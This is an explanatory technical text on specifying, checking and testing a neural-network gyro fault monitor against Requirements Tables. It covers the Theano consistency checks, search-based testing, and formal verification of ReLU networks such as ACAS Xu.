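Their definitions differ from those of SCR. A table is complete if, at every record of every trace and for every output, at least one row that mentions the output has a true precondition. It is consistent if, for every sequence of inputs, some sequence of outputs satisfies all the rows. Preconditions may therefore overlap as long as the postconditions are compatible. Consider these two rows:

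- Residual ≤ 5 ⇒ mQ − 0.1 ≤ cQ ≤ mQ + 0.1
- Residual ≥ 2 ⇒ Est − 2 ≤ cQ ≤ Est + 2

SCR's disjointness rule would forbid the whole overlap from 2 to 5. But with a reading of 3 and a prediction of 1, both rows permit any value from 2.9 to 3. With a reading of 5 and the same prediction, the upper row requires at least 4.9 and the lower row at most 3. The rows contradict each other once the residual exceeds 2.1, the sum of their margins. When a specification permits ranges, it is more useful to count an overlap as a contradiction only if it leaves the network no acceptable output.

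The gyro's Requirements Table is incomplete by the same definitions. If the writer puts the duration in row 3 into that row's precondition, as dur(Residual > 5) ≥ 0.06, no row constrains cReport during the first 0.06 seconds of a disagreement. This gap was deliberate, because it lets the network report a fault early, but the check can't distinguish an intentional gap from an oversight. The writer can show the intention by adding a row for this case that permits either value of cReport, which also makes the table complete.

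The definition of consistency has a weakness of its own for controllers. Consider the row

Residual > 5 ⇒ prev(cReport) = PitchGyro,

which demands a fault report one record before the disagreement. For any complete recording of the inputs, somebody can write down outputs that satisfy it, so the row is consistent. No controller can satisfy it in flight, because it would have to foresee the fault.

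### Why no tool can decide every table

Menghi and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide completeness for all tables. Suppose a table has two whole numbers u and v as inputs and a single row:

u² − 2v² − 1 ≠ 0 ⇒ y = 0.

The table has a gap wherever u² − 2v² equals 1, for example at u = 3 and v = 2, so it is complete exactly when that equation has no whole-number solutions. The same holds for any other polynomial with whole-number coefficients used in place of u² − 2v². An algorithm that could decide completeness for every table could therefore decide which of these equations have whole-number solutions, and mathematicians have proved that no algorithm can do that. A similar argument works for consistency, using a row that always applies and requires a polynomial to equal zero.

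The result is about tables in general, and many individual tables are still easy to check. Completeness is decidable if a table uses neither previous values nor durations and its conditions only add, subtract and compare real numbers. Each row of the flawed condition table above meets these restrictions once Est is given.

Theano translates a question about a table into a logical formula and passes it to Z3, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. To check completeness, Theano uses a formula stating that some trace contains a record where none of the preconditions for some output hold. The table has a gap if Z3 finds such a trace, and is complete if Z3 proves that none exists. Z3 may also return "unknown" or run out of time.

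The unbounded encodings describe traces of infinite length, so the formula contains statements about all positions in a trace. The bounded encodings consider only a fixed number of records and replace these statements with finite lists, which makes the formula easier to solve. If the bound is 100 records, any gap or contradiction the solver finds is real. If it finds none, one may still occur later in the trace, unless the engineer can show that 100 records are enough.

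In one of the test tables, a contradiction can appear only after many records. The output y starts at 0 and must increase by 1 whenever the input is positive, but once y reaches a threshold, its next value must be below that threshold. If the threshold is 50 and the input is always positive, y counts up to 50, and then one row requires the next value to be 51 while another requires it to be less than 50. A search of only the first 40 records would miss this contradiction.

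### What Theano could and could not decide

Menghi and colleagues found no public collection of flexible, stateful tables, so they made their own. They wrote four small tables, covering every combination of complete or incomplete and consistent or inconsistent. They then made 40 versions of each, each with a different threshold from 50 to 2,000, for a total of 160 tables. They ran every table ten times with each of eight encodings and allowed two hours per run. For the bounded encodings, they set the number of records just above the threshold.

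| What is true of the table | Unbounded encodings | Bounded encodings |
|---|---|---|
| complete | confirmed in at least 99.75% of runs | confirmed in at least 99.5% of runs |
| incomplete | "unknown" | gap found in at least 98% of runs |
| inconsistent | "unknown" | contradiction found in at least 98% of runs |
| consistent | "unknown" | no answer within two hours |

The successful bounded runs usually took seconds and never more than three minutes. Confirming consistency is harder than refuting it, because the solver has to rule out every bad input sequence instead of finding one. With a threshold of only 10, the bounded encodings confirmed consistency in every run for one of the two consistent designs and in 82.5 per cent of runs for the other, but single runs took up to 100 minutes. With a threshold of 15, the confirmation rates fell to zero and 25 per cent, respectively.

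The benchmark is an easier test of the tool than its size suggests. The 160 tables are based on only four designs of three rows each, and their authors knew how many records the search needed because they had chosen the thresholds. An engineer with a real table may not know this number. Menghi and colleagues suggest raising the number of records step by step, and treating the absence of contradictions as grounds for more confidence, not as proof. The gyro table should be easier to check than most, since its rows refer back only to the last three clock intervals and the previous fault report. A specification with a one-minute timer would need traces of more than 3,000 records at 50 pulses per second.

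The published 2025 article adds a practical example from the car industry, a Requirements Table in 14 successive versions. Menghi and colleagues report that Theano found two versions inconsistent and five incomplete. This is better evidence of usefulness than the synthetic tables, because nobody planted the faults for the experiment, but it comes from only one table. The twelve versions in which Theano found no inconsistency may still contain contradictions that its search did not reach.

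### A table that passes and is still wrong

Zanenga, Bisceglia and colleagues (2025), in *Theano*, demonstrate the tool on a cruise control. The inputs are the current speed cs and the target speed ts, in kilometres per hour, and th is the throttle. Their first version has a single row, which requires the throttle to rise when the car is too slow. Theano reports that the table is incomplete because nothing covers a car at or above the target speed. The next two versions have three rows:

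| Row | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | cs < ts ⇒ th > prev(th) | cs ≤ ts ⇒ th ≥ prev(th) |
| 2 | cs > ts ⇒ th < prev(th) | cs ≥ ts ⇒ th ≤ prev(th) |
| 3 | ts − 2 ≤ cs ≤ ts + 2 ⇒ th = prev(th) | ts − 2 ≤ cs ≤ ts + 2 ⇒ th = prev(th) |

Version 2 is complete but inconsistent. When the current value is 99 and the target is 100, row 1 requires the throttle to rise but row 3 requires it to stay the same. In version 3, rows 1 and 2 also accept an unchanged throttle, and Theano finds no fault.

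But a controller that never moves the throttle now satisfies every row at every speed. At 60 with a target of 100, version 2 required the throttle to rise, whereas version 3 requires only that it not fall. The repair removed the contradiction, but the table no longer requires the controller to bring the car toward its target speed, which is the purpose of a cruise control. The writers could instead have kept the strict inequalities and limited rows 1 and 2 to speeds more than 2 away from the target. That table could still require the throttle to rise when it is already fully open, and a checker can report this only if someone has specified that the throttle has a maximum.

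The gyro tables can fail in the same way. If a typing error turns the limit of 5 degrees per second into 50, coverage and disjointness still hold, because neither formula refers to what the aircraft needs. The oracle will then pass a network that accepts a gyro reading 40 degrees per second too high. To find such an error, someone who knows the aircraft has to watch the tables run, or state a separate property, such as a maximum error in the validated rate, and check the tables against it. Checking against a property works best when it is written by someone who did not write the tables.

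## Running the tables beside the network in simulation

Once the tables have passed these checks, engineers can run them and the network on the same inputs and compare the results. Alexander and colleagues planned such a test to decide whether their neural network could be certified as the fault-tolerance function of the flight control system.

### The arrangement planned in 2000

The network and the SCR specification both receive sensor readings and pilot commands from earlier flight simulations. The network returns a fault report and validated measurements or commands, which drive a certified flight simulator that computes how the aircraft would move. The specification produces its own fault report.

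The report check then tests whether the two fault reports are logically equal. The manoeuvrability check compares the simulated aircraft's state with the pilot's commands, using a law that defines adequate manoeuvrability, and returns true or false. A failed pitch gyro could produce any combination of results from the two checks.

| Fault reports | Aircraft follows the pilot | What the network may have done |
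|---|---|---|
| equal | yes | identified the gyro and substituted a good estimate |
| differ | yes | substituted a good estimate but reported the fault late |
| equal | no | identified the gyro but substituted a poor estimate |
| differ | no | continued to use the failed gyro |

A recording of a healthy flight tests only for false alarms. To test for missed faults, engineers can overwrite the gyro's readings from some pulse onward with values that a failed gyro produces, such as −90 degrees per second for loss of power.

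SCR processes one change at a time, so someone also has to convert each recording into a sequence of single changes. If all ten sensor readings change between two pulses, the tables need ten steps for the readings and one for the pulse. Ten minutes of flight at 50 pulses per second then require 330,000 steps, not counting the pilot's inputs.

Recorded inputs are repeatable, so engineers can test two networks on the same flight. However, a recording doesn't respond to what the network does. If the network substitutes a poor estimate and the simulated aircraft begins to pitch up too fast, the network still receives sensor readings from the original flight, in which nothing went wrong. The recorded pilot doesn't push the stick forward to correct the motion either. The manoeuvrability check therefore compares the simulated aircraft's motion with commands given to the original one, and the comparison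 becomes less meaningful as the two flights diverge. Feeding the simulator's own sensor readings back to the network and the tables would fix the sensor problem, but the pilot's commands would still have to come from a pilot model or a person at the controls.

It is unclear whether anyone carried out the plan, and no published results from it have turned up. Members of the group later wrote specifications in relational algebra. Other work turned to verifying networks that keep learning. *Towards the verification and validation of online learning systems*, by Mili, Jiang and colleagues, offers a framework for reasoning about such networks and some preliminary results on neural network models. *An Approach to V&V of Embedded Adaptive Systems*, by Liu, Yerramalla and colleagues, addresses the same problem. The 2000 plan explains how a table could be used to judge a network, but provides no evidence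 of how well this would work.

### A failed gyro, pulse by pulse

The following made-up trace uses the invented pitch-gyro tables, in the version that changes mode only at a clock pulse. The aircraft pitches up at a steady 2 degrees per second, and the rate predicted from the other sensors is exactly right. At pulse 1 the gyro loses its signal and begins to read −10. Each row gives the values after the tables have processed all of that pulse's changes.

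| Pulse | Gyro reading | Residual | Gyro mode | Count | Table's report | Network's report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | Trusted | 0 | None | None |
| 1 | −10 | 12 | Suspect | 0 | None | None |
| 2 | −10 | 12 | Suspect | 1 | None | None |
| 3 | −10 | 12 | Suspect | 2 | None | None |
| 4 | −10 | 12 | Failed | 3 | PitchGyro | None |
| 5 | −10 | 12 | Failed | 3 | PitchGyro | None |
| 6 | −10 | 12 | Failed | 3 | PitchGyro | PitchGyro |

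The tables report the fault at pulse 4, three pulses after the gyro becomes suspect. The network reports it at pulse 6, which is 0.04 seconds later at 50 pulses per second. If the reports must be equal at every pulse, the network fails at pulses 4 and 5. The plan from 2000 calls for logical equality and mentions no permitted delay, so this network would fail under a literal reading.

A tester can permit a delay of d pulses by comparing the network's report with the table's recent reports as well as its present one. If N(k) and T(k) are the network's and the table's reports at pulse k, the rule is

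N(k) must equal at least one of T(k), T(k−1), …, T(k−d).

With d = 2, the network passes because its report of None at pulse 5 matches T(3). It would fail if it still reported None at pulse 6, because T(4), T(5) and T(6) all name the pitch gyro. With d = 1, the network fails at pulse 5.

The rule permits late reports but not early ones. A network that named the gyro at pulse 3 would fail because the table had not yet reported anything. The rule also lets the network switch back and forth between reports at pulses 4 and 5, since either is acceptable there. Adding a requirement that the network never withdraw a report would prevent this.

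If the tables were changed to wait five pulses instead of three, a network that reported at pulse 4 would be early and fail. The gyro's Requirements Table sets only a latest time for the report, so extending the duration in its third row from 0.06 to 0.10 seconds would permit any report from pulse 1 to pulse 6. As Menghi and colleagues note, such a table shows whether the requirement is met at each point in the simulation, so a tester could see exactly when a late network broke the rule.

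The acceptable delay depends on what the network does before it reports the fault. Suppose two networks report it equally late. The first substitutes the estimate at pulse 1, so the control law receives a good value throughout and only the message to the pilot is late. The second passes on the reading of −10 until it reports the fault, so for five pulses, or 0.1 seconds, the control law receives a rate that is 12 degrees per second too low. If the control law sums the rates to track the pitch angle, the angle will be wrong by 1.2 degrees. The two networks produce identical fault reports, so the report check can't distinguish them. The permitted delay should be short enough to be safe with the second network, unless another requirement rules that network out.

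Another kind of mismatch appears later in the trace, at pulse 50, when the pilot lowers the nose and the true pitch rate becomes −8. The failed gyro still reads −10, so the residual falls to 2. The tables continue to report a fault because no transition leads out of Failed. A frozen network that receives only the present readings can't do the same, because a healthy gyro with a small error could produce exactly these inputs. Such a network couldn't have counted three pulses either. More training won't fix this, so its designers have to add earlier readings or its own earlier outputs to its inputs.

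### What a mismatch can mean

When the network and the tables disagree, someone still has to find out why. In simulation, unlike in flight, the tester has a record of which faults the test introduced and when. If the test disabled the pitch gyro and the network's output indicates a roll gyro fault, the network is wrong whatever the tables require.

Sometimes the same record points to a mistake in the tables. The pitch-gyro tables, for example, can miss an intermittent fault that a network might report if its training examples included loose connectors. The report check would count that as a failure, but the aircraft's engineers might prefer the network's behaviour and change the tables. If they do, they should repeat the earlier tests, because a revised table can change the verdicts on flights that already passed.

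Other mismatches arise because a comparison is stricter than the requirement behind it. Suppose the network's estimate of the pitch rate may differ from Est by up to 2 degrees per second, and the tables report a gyro fault when the gyro's reading differs from Est by more than 5. If the gyro sticks at −3.5 while Est is 2, the residual is 5.5 and the tables report a fault. A network that estimates 1.4 computes a residual of only 4.9 and reports no fault. Its estimate is well within the permitted margin, but its fault report doesn't match the tables'. In general, an estimate that may be off by 2 can lead to the opposite conclusion whenever the residual lies between 3 and 7. A consistent specification would either accept both reports in that range or require a more accurate estimate.

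The flight simulator can also be at fault. In the planned arrangement, both fault reports depend only on the recorded inputs, so the simulator that the network drives does not affect them. If the reports agree but the manoeuvrability check fails, the simulator is one possible cause. However, the recordings also came from simulations, so an unrealistic model of gusts or sensor noise could still affect the reports.

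Rushby's *Certification for Adaptive Controls* lists ways an individual airplane can differ from its designers' model, including actuator performance, dents and dirt on its surfaces, and weight distribution. Designers of conventional controllers allow for this with gain and phase margins, which measure how much the strength or timing of the aircraft's response can change before control becomes unstable. A tester can apply the same idea to a failed simulation by repeating it with slightly different weights and actuator speeds. If the network fails every time, an inaccurate weight or actuator model is unlikely to be the cause. If it fails only at one exact weight, the engineers need better data on the aircraft before they can blame the network, though they still have reason to worry because the network is evidently close to its limit.

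### Errors that both sides share

Agreement between the network and the tables is weaker evidence if they share a source of error. For example, an accelerometer doesn't directly measure the acceleration a in the earlier relation for pitch rate, Q = dα/dt + a/V. In steady upright flight it reads 9.8 metres per second squared although a is zero, so the software has to subtract 9.8. In steady inverted flight it reads −9.8, and the software should add 9.8.

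Suppose the engineers who write the tables and those who prepare the training data both use a formula that always subtracts 9.8. In inverted flight at 200 metres per second, the formula gives an acceleration of −19.6 and a pitch rate of −0.098 radians per second, or about −5.6 degrees per second. The true rate is zero, as the healthy gyro correctly reads. The residual of 5.6 exceeds the limit of 5, so the tables report a failed gyro after three more pulses. A network that has learned the formula accurately reports the same failure, so the report check shows perfect agreement.

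Testers would catch this error by checking either the test record, which shows that nobody had introduced a fault, or the true pitch rate, which a simulator computes as part of the aircraft's state. The comparison between the two reports uses neither, so testers should add both. They also need to include inverted flight in the recordings, but may omit it if they share the assumption that led to the error.

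The simulator can be another source of shared error. If the same simulator generates the training data, the test recordings and the aircraft's response, its errors affect all three in the same way. For example, it might leave out a vibration that disturbs the real angle-of-attack sensor. The training data then lacks the vibration, the tables set a limit that doesn't account for it, and the simulated flights don't reveal the omission. Data from a real aircraft, or from a simulator that another team developed, would be a more independent check.

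Faults that nobody has considered have a similar effect. If the tables and the training set both cover loss of signal, power and ground but omit slow drift, the test recordings probably omit it too.

### Searching for flights that break the table

Even a good set of recordings can miss a failure that occurs only in a narrow range of readings. In the example where the network's estimate is 1.4 and Est is 2, the tables and the network differ only if the failed gyro reads between −3.6 and −3. Loss of signal can produce readings from −22 to 0. If these are equally likely, fewer than 3 in 100 fall within that range, and a set of ten recordings would miss it about three times out of four.

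Search-based testing generates new inputs automatically and uses the result of each simulation to choose the next. To guide the search, it needs a number that indicates how close a simulation came to a violation. Formica, George and colleagues (2025), in *Search-based Testing of Simulink Models with Requirements Tables*, compute this number from the table itself. Each row has a satisfaction degree, which is positive if the row holds and negative if the system violates it. The rules for a postcondition are simple:

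- a ≥ b has the degree a − b;
- "and" takes the smaller of two degrees, and "or" takes the larger;
- "not" reverses the sign.

The degree of the whole table is the minimum over its rows:

sd(table) = min(sd(row₁), sd(row₂), …, sd(rowₙ)).

Their program turns each row into a small state machine. While the precondition is false, the row's degree is infinite, so it has no effect on the minimum. If the row specifies a duration, the degree stays infinite until the precondition has held for that long. After that, the postcondition determines the degree. The program also keeps the lowest value reached, so the final number is the value at the worst moment of the simulation.

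The gyro's Requirements Table has a row that requires the validated rate cQ to lie within 2 degrees per second of Est. The rules give it the degree

min(cQ − (Est − 2), (Est + 2) − cQ) = 2 − |cQ − Est|.

When Est is 2 and the network outputs 2.8, the degree is 1.2. An output of 4.5 gives a degree of −0.5, which is a violation. If a change in the simulated flight reduces the degree from 1.2 to 0.7, the search can try further changes of the same kind.

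Taking the minimum is a choice, which Formica and colleagues illustrate with a steam condenser whose temperature must exceed 79.3 and whose pressure must lie between 87 and 87.5. In one case, the temperature is 79.300001, almost at its limit, and the pressure is 87.25, in the middle of its range. In another, the temperature is 79.35 and the pressure is 87.45, both 0.05 from a limit. The minimum ranks the first case as closer to a violation, but an average could rank the second as closer.

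The minimum also compares quantities in different units. A margin of 2 degrees per second is only 0.035 radians per second, so a row written in radians per second would nearly always have the lowest degree, and the search would neglect the other rows. Dividing each degree by the width of its permitted range would reduce this problem.

Fault reports need different treatment because they are either right or wrong. Suppose the report is a number, 0 for None and 1 for PitchGyro. The rules turn an equality a = b into −|a − b|, so a correct report has degree 0 and an incorrect one −1. A correct report has the same degree however close it was to being wrong, so the degree can't guide the search toward an incorrect one. The table also takes the minimum over its rows, so a row with degree 0 hides the positive degrees of the others. The network could come closer to violating the margin on cQ without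 changing the table's degree.

One solution is to measure how late the report is. If the permitted delay is two pulses, the degree can be 2 minus the number of pulses by which the network lags behind the tables. The network in the trace gets 0 because it lags by exactly two pulses, so it just passes. The tester can then search for flights that delay the report further. Searching for late reports and inaccurate estimates separately keeps this number from hiding the degree of cQ.

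The engineer also has to describe the possible inputs with a few parameters. For the pitch gyro, these might be the moment of failure, the reading after failure, and the time and size of a stick movement. The parameters should guarantee that a fault occurs, because otherwise the rows about failed gyros keep an infinite degree, which doesn't help the search find inputs that make those rows apply.

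### What the 2025 study found

Formica and colleagues tested the method on 60 pairs of a model and a Requirements Table. They made the pairs by varying the parameters of three models and the thresholds in the tables. The models were a car's automatic transmission, a cruise controller and a tutorial example from MathWorks, and none was an aircraft. They ran the search once for each pair and repeated it four times where it had found no failure.

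| Model | Pairs | Failure found in the first run | Failure found within five runs | Average iterations when the first run succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| automatic transmission | 24 | 23 | 24 | 122.0 |
| cruise controller | 24 | 12 | 18 | 7.2 |
| MathWorks tutorial | 12 | 7 | 7 | 13.4 |
| all | 60 | 42 | 49 | 71.1 |

The first runs found failures in 70 per cent of the pairs. Successful runs needed an average of 71.1 iterations (simulated tests). Two difficult cases, which took 972 and 1,178 iterations, account for most of this average. The other 40 averaged about 21.

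The repeated runs show that a search that finds no failure proves little. Seven of the 18 pairs that survived the first run failed in a later one. Formica and colleagues give a better reason to stop searching for failures in the five surviving pairs of the tutorial model, which is that whenever a precondition holds in these models, the outputs necessarily satisfy the postcondition.

The cruise controller results give little evidence of how well the satisfaction degree guides the choice of inputs. A single simulation took 48.3 seconds, so the researchers limited each run to 20 iterations and chose the inputs at random, using the degree only to decide whether the controller had failed. For the other two models, they allowed 1,500 iterations and used simulated annealing, a method that makes random changes, keeps those that lower the degree, and occasionally accepts a worse result to avoid getting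 stuck. An accurate flight simulator may be as slow as the cruise controller's, which would make random search the practical option there too.

No earlier tool searched for failures from Requirements Tables, so the study had no direct competitor. On the original transmission model, the method needed nine iterations, while tools that use logical formulas needed between 2 and 122. Some of those tools had a harder task, because they searched inputs with ten parameters instead of five. MathWorks' test generator can read Requirements Tables, but it worked only with the tutorial model because it does not support some common blocks, such as integrators. This would be a serious limitation for flight control, since a simulated aircraft has to integrate accelerations to obtain its speed.

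The tutorial model also shows how much a verdict can depend on a threshold. Its table requires each output to exceed a threshold when the corresponding input is positive. Formica and colleagues made three versions of the model in which a small part of one input leaked into the other output. The search found failures in all three versions when the threshold was 0, but in none when it was −0.5. The defect was the same at both thresholds, so someone who knows the purpose of the system has to decide whether it matters.

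Three failures occurred in versions of the cruise controller where an earlier tool had found none. The car's speed did not stay within 3 kilometres per hour of the desired speed once 30 seconds had passed since the last change. Tests with an industrial driving simulator confirmed the violations. However, the researchers had rebuilt the vehicle model on a new computer, and they acknowledge that its mass or other properties may differ from the original's. They offer this as a reason they did not reproduce some of the earlier study's violations, but it could equally have caused the new ones. It is therefore less certain that the failures would occur in the original car, though they are real for the rebuilt one.

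### Searches on neural controllers and on aircraft

In *BEACON*, Yancosek and Baheri (2024) searched for failures in a neural controller and an F-16 controller. They wrote the requirements in signal temporal logic, a formal language for timing conditions such as "always" and "within two seconds", and used similar rules to calculate the degree to which each requirement was satisfied. Their search combined a statistical model, which predicts where failures are likely, with an evolutionary method that moves the search toward the worst results so far.

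The neural network in their study controls an electromagnet that holds a magnet in the air. The magnet must stay below 3.9 millimetres and settle at each new reference height within two seconds. The search varied eight reference heights. With a budget of 200 simulations, at best 87.5 per cent of the simulations it ran violated a requirement. The evolutionary method alone reached 91.9 per cent but used 1,157 simulations on average. These percentages measure how efficiently a search finds failures, not how likely the controller is to fail in normal use.

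The F-16 controller is meant to prevent collisions with the ground, and Yancosek and Baheri do not describe it as neural. The requirement is that altitude stay above zero for 15 seconds. The search varied the initial altitude, speed and three attitude angles, and up to 89.9 per cent of its simulations ended in a violation. If the listed pitch angles are in radians, they range from −97 to −90 degrees, so every flight begins with the nose pointing straight down or slightly beyond. The lowest initial altitude is 900 and the speeds range from 340 to 740. If both use the same unit of length, an aircraft flying straight down from that altitude at those speeds would reach the ground in 1.2 to 2.6 seconds. Perhaps no controller could recover from some of these dives, in which case the violations are due more to the choice of starting conditions than to the controller.

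A search for failures in a gyro-monitoring network would need similar care, because if it can choose any combination of readings, it will soon find some that no aircraft could produce. The assumptions in a Requirements Table can exclude such combinations. The search would also face a difficulty that Yancosek and Baheri acknowledge in their method, which assumes that a small change in the inputs causes only a small change in the degree of satisfaction. The gyro tables violate this assumption by design, since a residual of 5.1 leads to a different row from 4.9.

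Engineers also apply automatic search to conventional flight software. Hochwarth, Lee and colleagues (2021) report in *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Software* that their method has shown promise in finding rare errors in complex aerospace software, including flight management systems. The method tests software in simulated operating conditions, so its results also depend on how realistic those conditions are.

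## Proving that a trained network satisfies a table

Simulated flights test a network only on the inputs that occur in them. A frozen network allows a stronger check because it is a fixed formula. A program can search for an input that makes the network violate a row of the table. If the program proves that no such input exists, the network satisfies that row for every input the row covers.

### A row as a question for a solver

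A network N violates a row if some input x satisfies

pre(x) ∧ ¬post(x, N(x)).

The precondition defines a region of inputs, and the negated postcondition defines the forbidden outputs. A solver searches the region for an input that makes the network produce a forbidden output. It may find one (a counterexample), prove that there is none, or run out of time. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual competition in which all the tools receive their questions in this form.

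Some rows need preparation before they can be proved. The gyro's Requirements Table requires the validated rate cQ to stay within 2 degrees per second of Est when the gyro disagrees with the prediction. Because Est is an input, the limits on the output change with the input, and for a long time the competition's question language could not express such limits. An engineer can add a final layer that outputs cQ − Est, which has fixed limits of −2 and 2. One benchmark, a network that steers a taxiing aircraft, uses the same technique.

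A row with a duration refers to the past. If the network receives its past readings as extra inputs, the row on late fault reports becomes an input region in which four successive residuals all exceed 5. If the network instead receives its own previous report, the verification question involves several applications of the same network. VNN-LIB, the language for writing verification questions, could not express this kind of question until version 2.0 appeared in 2026.

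### One row on a three-neuron network

The most common neuron in this work is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. It computes max(0, z), so it leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

Let d = mQ − Est be the amount by which the gyro reads above the prediction. To keep the arithmetic short, this invented network handles only positive d. It outputs a correction c, and the software sets cQ = Est + c. The network starts with two neurons:

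- h₁ = max(0, d)
- h₂ = max(0, d − 5)
- c = h₁ − 2h₂

The correction equals d up to d = 5, so cQ equals the gyro reading, as the table requires for a trusted gyro. Beyond d = 5, the correction shrinks.

The table requires c to lie between −2 and 2 as soon as d exceeds 5. At d = 5.5 the network gives 5.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 4.5, which is a counterexample. More training can't remove it. The row for a trusted gyro requires at least 4.9 at d = 5, the row for a disagreement requires at most 2 immediately above 5, and the output of a ReLU network never jumps. The writers of the table can leave the switch to ordinary software, or they can give the network room for a transition. Suppose they add a row that permits any value from Est to mQ while d is between 5 and 8, and start the disagreement row at 8. With a largest possible d of 20, the question is now:

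Is there a d with 8 ≤ d ≤ 20 and either c < −2 or c > 2?

In this range both neurons are active, meaning that their inputs are positive. Then h₁ = d and h₂ = d − 5, so c = 10 − d. At d = 13 the correction is −3, another counterexample. This one is a defect of the network, and the designer repairs it with a third neuron:

- h₃ = max(0, d − 10)
- c = h₁ − 2h₂ + h₃

The simplest way to check the repaired network is to compute a range for each neuron separately. h₁ lies between 8 and 20, h₂ between 3 and 15, and h₃ between 0 and 10, so the output lies between 8 − 30 + 0 = −22 and 20 − 6 + 10 = 24. This range is correct but too wide to be useful, because its lower bound combines the smallest h₁ with the largest h₂, although both depend on the same d.

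Splitting into cases gives the exact answer. Only h₃ can be either active or inactive in this range.

- If d ≤ 10, then h₃ = 0 and c = 10 − d, which lies between 0 and 2.
- If d ≥ 10, then h₃ = d − 10 and c = 0.

Both cases satisfy the row, so the network satisfies it for all infinitely many values of d. However, each undecided neuron can double the number of cases, so 300 undecided neurons could produce about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases.

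Solvers therefore try to avoid splitting by enclosing a neuron between straight lines. For d from 8 to 20, h₃ is at least d − 10 and at most (5/6)(d − 8). Substituting these lines gives

0 ≤ c ≤ 10/3 − d/6.

The upper limit has a maximum of 2, at d = 8, so this calculation proves the row without splitting into cases. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, uses such linear bounds and splits into cases where they are too loose.

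### From one row to a state machine

Attala, Cavalcanti and Woodcock, in *Modelling and Verifying Robotic Software that uses Neural Networks*, compare a trained ReLU network with a complete state machine. Their example is a Segway's balance controller. The original controller multiplies the angle error by a constant P and the change in error by a constant D, then adds the two. The network conforms to it if every output stays within a tolerance ε of this sum.

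The method divides each input's range into intervals, which splits the input space into boxes, and runs one query per box in the solver Marabou. If a box fails, Marabou returns an input that the designers can use for retraining. The published formula compares the network's output in each box with the original controller's smallest and largest values in that box, so the tolerance it proves is ε plus the controller's variation within the box. With P = 10, D = 1 and boxes 0.1 wide, this variation is 1.1. Smaller boxes reduce it but require more queries.

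The method covers only controllers that remember nothing from one cycle to the next. The gyro tables keep a mode and a count from pulse to pulse, so it does not cover them. Designers could keep the mode and the count in ordinary software and train a network only to compute Est, which needs no such memory.

### ACAS Xu and its two kinds of table

The 45 ACAS Xu networks are the best-known test case for these methods. Each network covers one previous advisory and one of nine intervals of time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and the speeds of both aircraft. It has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons each and outputs a score for each of the five advisories. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

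The networks approximate a lookup table, which differs from a requirement table in almost everything except its layout.

| | Lookup table | Requirement table |
|---|---|---|
| One entry covers | a single point on a grid of states | every state that meets a condition |
| One entry contains | numerical scores for the advisories | a value or a permitted range |
| Origin | an optimisation that weighs collisions against needless alerts | engineers who write and review the cases |

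In the terms used earlier, the lookup table is a design. Once the designers have fixed a rule for states between grid points, the table provides a reference output for every state, so testers can compare the network with it anywhere without writing a list of cases. But a mismatch need not be an error. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that the continuous network can sometimes outperform the discrete table. A network that matched the table everywhere would also repeat any mistakes in it.

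The network is unlikely to match the table exactly. If the software uses the nearest grid point, the table's advisory can change only at the edges of grid cells, while the network's advisory changes wherever two scores cross, which will rarely be along those edges.

This suggests a mixed design that uses the network in cells where a solver can prove that its advisory matches the table's, and keeps the original table entries elsewhere. The proofs would make this design as safe as the lookup table, but no safer. If they covered 95 per cent of a two-gigabyte table, about 100 megabytes would remain, plus an index of the retained cells. The designers could save more storage by also accepting an advisory that the table gives at a neighbouring grid point, but they would have to justify that looser rule. Clavière and colleagues suggest a related arrangement, in which a monitor switches to a more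 robust controller where they could not prove the network safe.

### Ten properties and their results

Katz and colleagues checked the networks against ten properties. Each has the form of a requirement row, with a situation and a condition on the output.

| Property | Situation | Requirement | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | intruder distant and much slower | the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | proved for 41 networks, 4 timed out | 110 |
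| 2 | similar to 1 | "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | proved for 1, violated by 35 | 23 |
| 3, 4 | intruder directly ahead | never "clear of conflict" | proved for 42 networks each | 11 |
| 5 | intruder near, approaching from the left | "strong right" | proved for 1 | 5 |
| 7 | large vertical separation | no strong turn | timed out | |
| 8 | large vertical separation, previous advisory "weak left" | "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | violated by 1 | 11 |
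| 6, 9, 10 | other specific regions | consistent advisories | proved for 1 network each | 83 |

Property 2 failed almost everywhere, but the researchers later judged the behaviour acceptable. The networks have a strong bias toward repeating the previous advisory, so an aircraft that is already turning may continue to turn even when the intruder is far away. The requirement did not distinguish between previous advisories. A table with one row for each would have made this omission easier to notice before the 23-hour solver run.

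The Reluplex solver extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear inequalities. It treats each neuron's input and output as two variables that may temporarily violate the ReLU rule. It then repairs the violations one at a time, and splits a neuron into its two cases only after five repairs have failed. Splitting about a tenth of the neurons was often enough. Reluplex solved each of eight simpler questions about two of the networks in at most 93 seconds. Z3, the general solver that Theano uses to check tables, solved none of them within four hours.

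The ten properties are far from a complete specification. For example, only one network had to satisfy property 5. Many encounters also lie outside all ten situations, and in those encounters any advisory satisfies the properties.

### Where the tools stand

In 2025, VNN-COMP had 8 teams and 25 benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In 2026, 11 teams entered 13 tools, and the 30 benchmarks contained 3,618 questions. Vibecheck and PyRAT finished behind α,β-CROWN.

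ACAS Xu remains one of the benchmarks. Properties 1 to 4 now apply to all 45 networks and the others to one network each, for a total of 186 questions. A tool has 116 seconds per question, or six hours in total, whereas the Reluplex runs that finished took about ten days. The organisers set the limit to fit their budget, so the limit alone is not evidence that tools can answer every question in time.

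Other benchmarks include networks with up to 138 million parameters, compared with 13,000 for an ACAS Xu network. Size alone is a poor guide to difficulty, because questions about large image classifiers usually concern small changes to one image, while a row about an aircraft may cover a wide range of speeds and angles. Image classifiers can still be too hard for the best tool, α,β-CROWN, which failed to answer 2,994 questions in one set of 60,000 within 1,000 seconds each.

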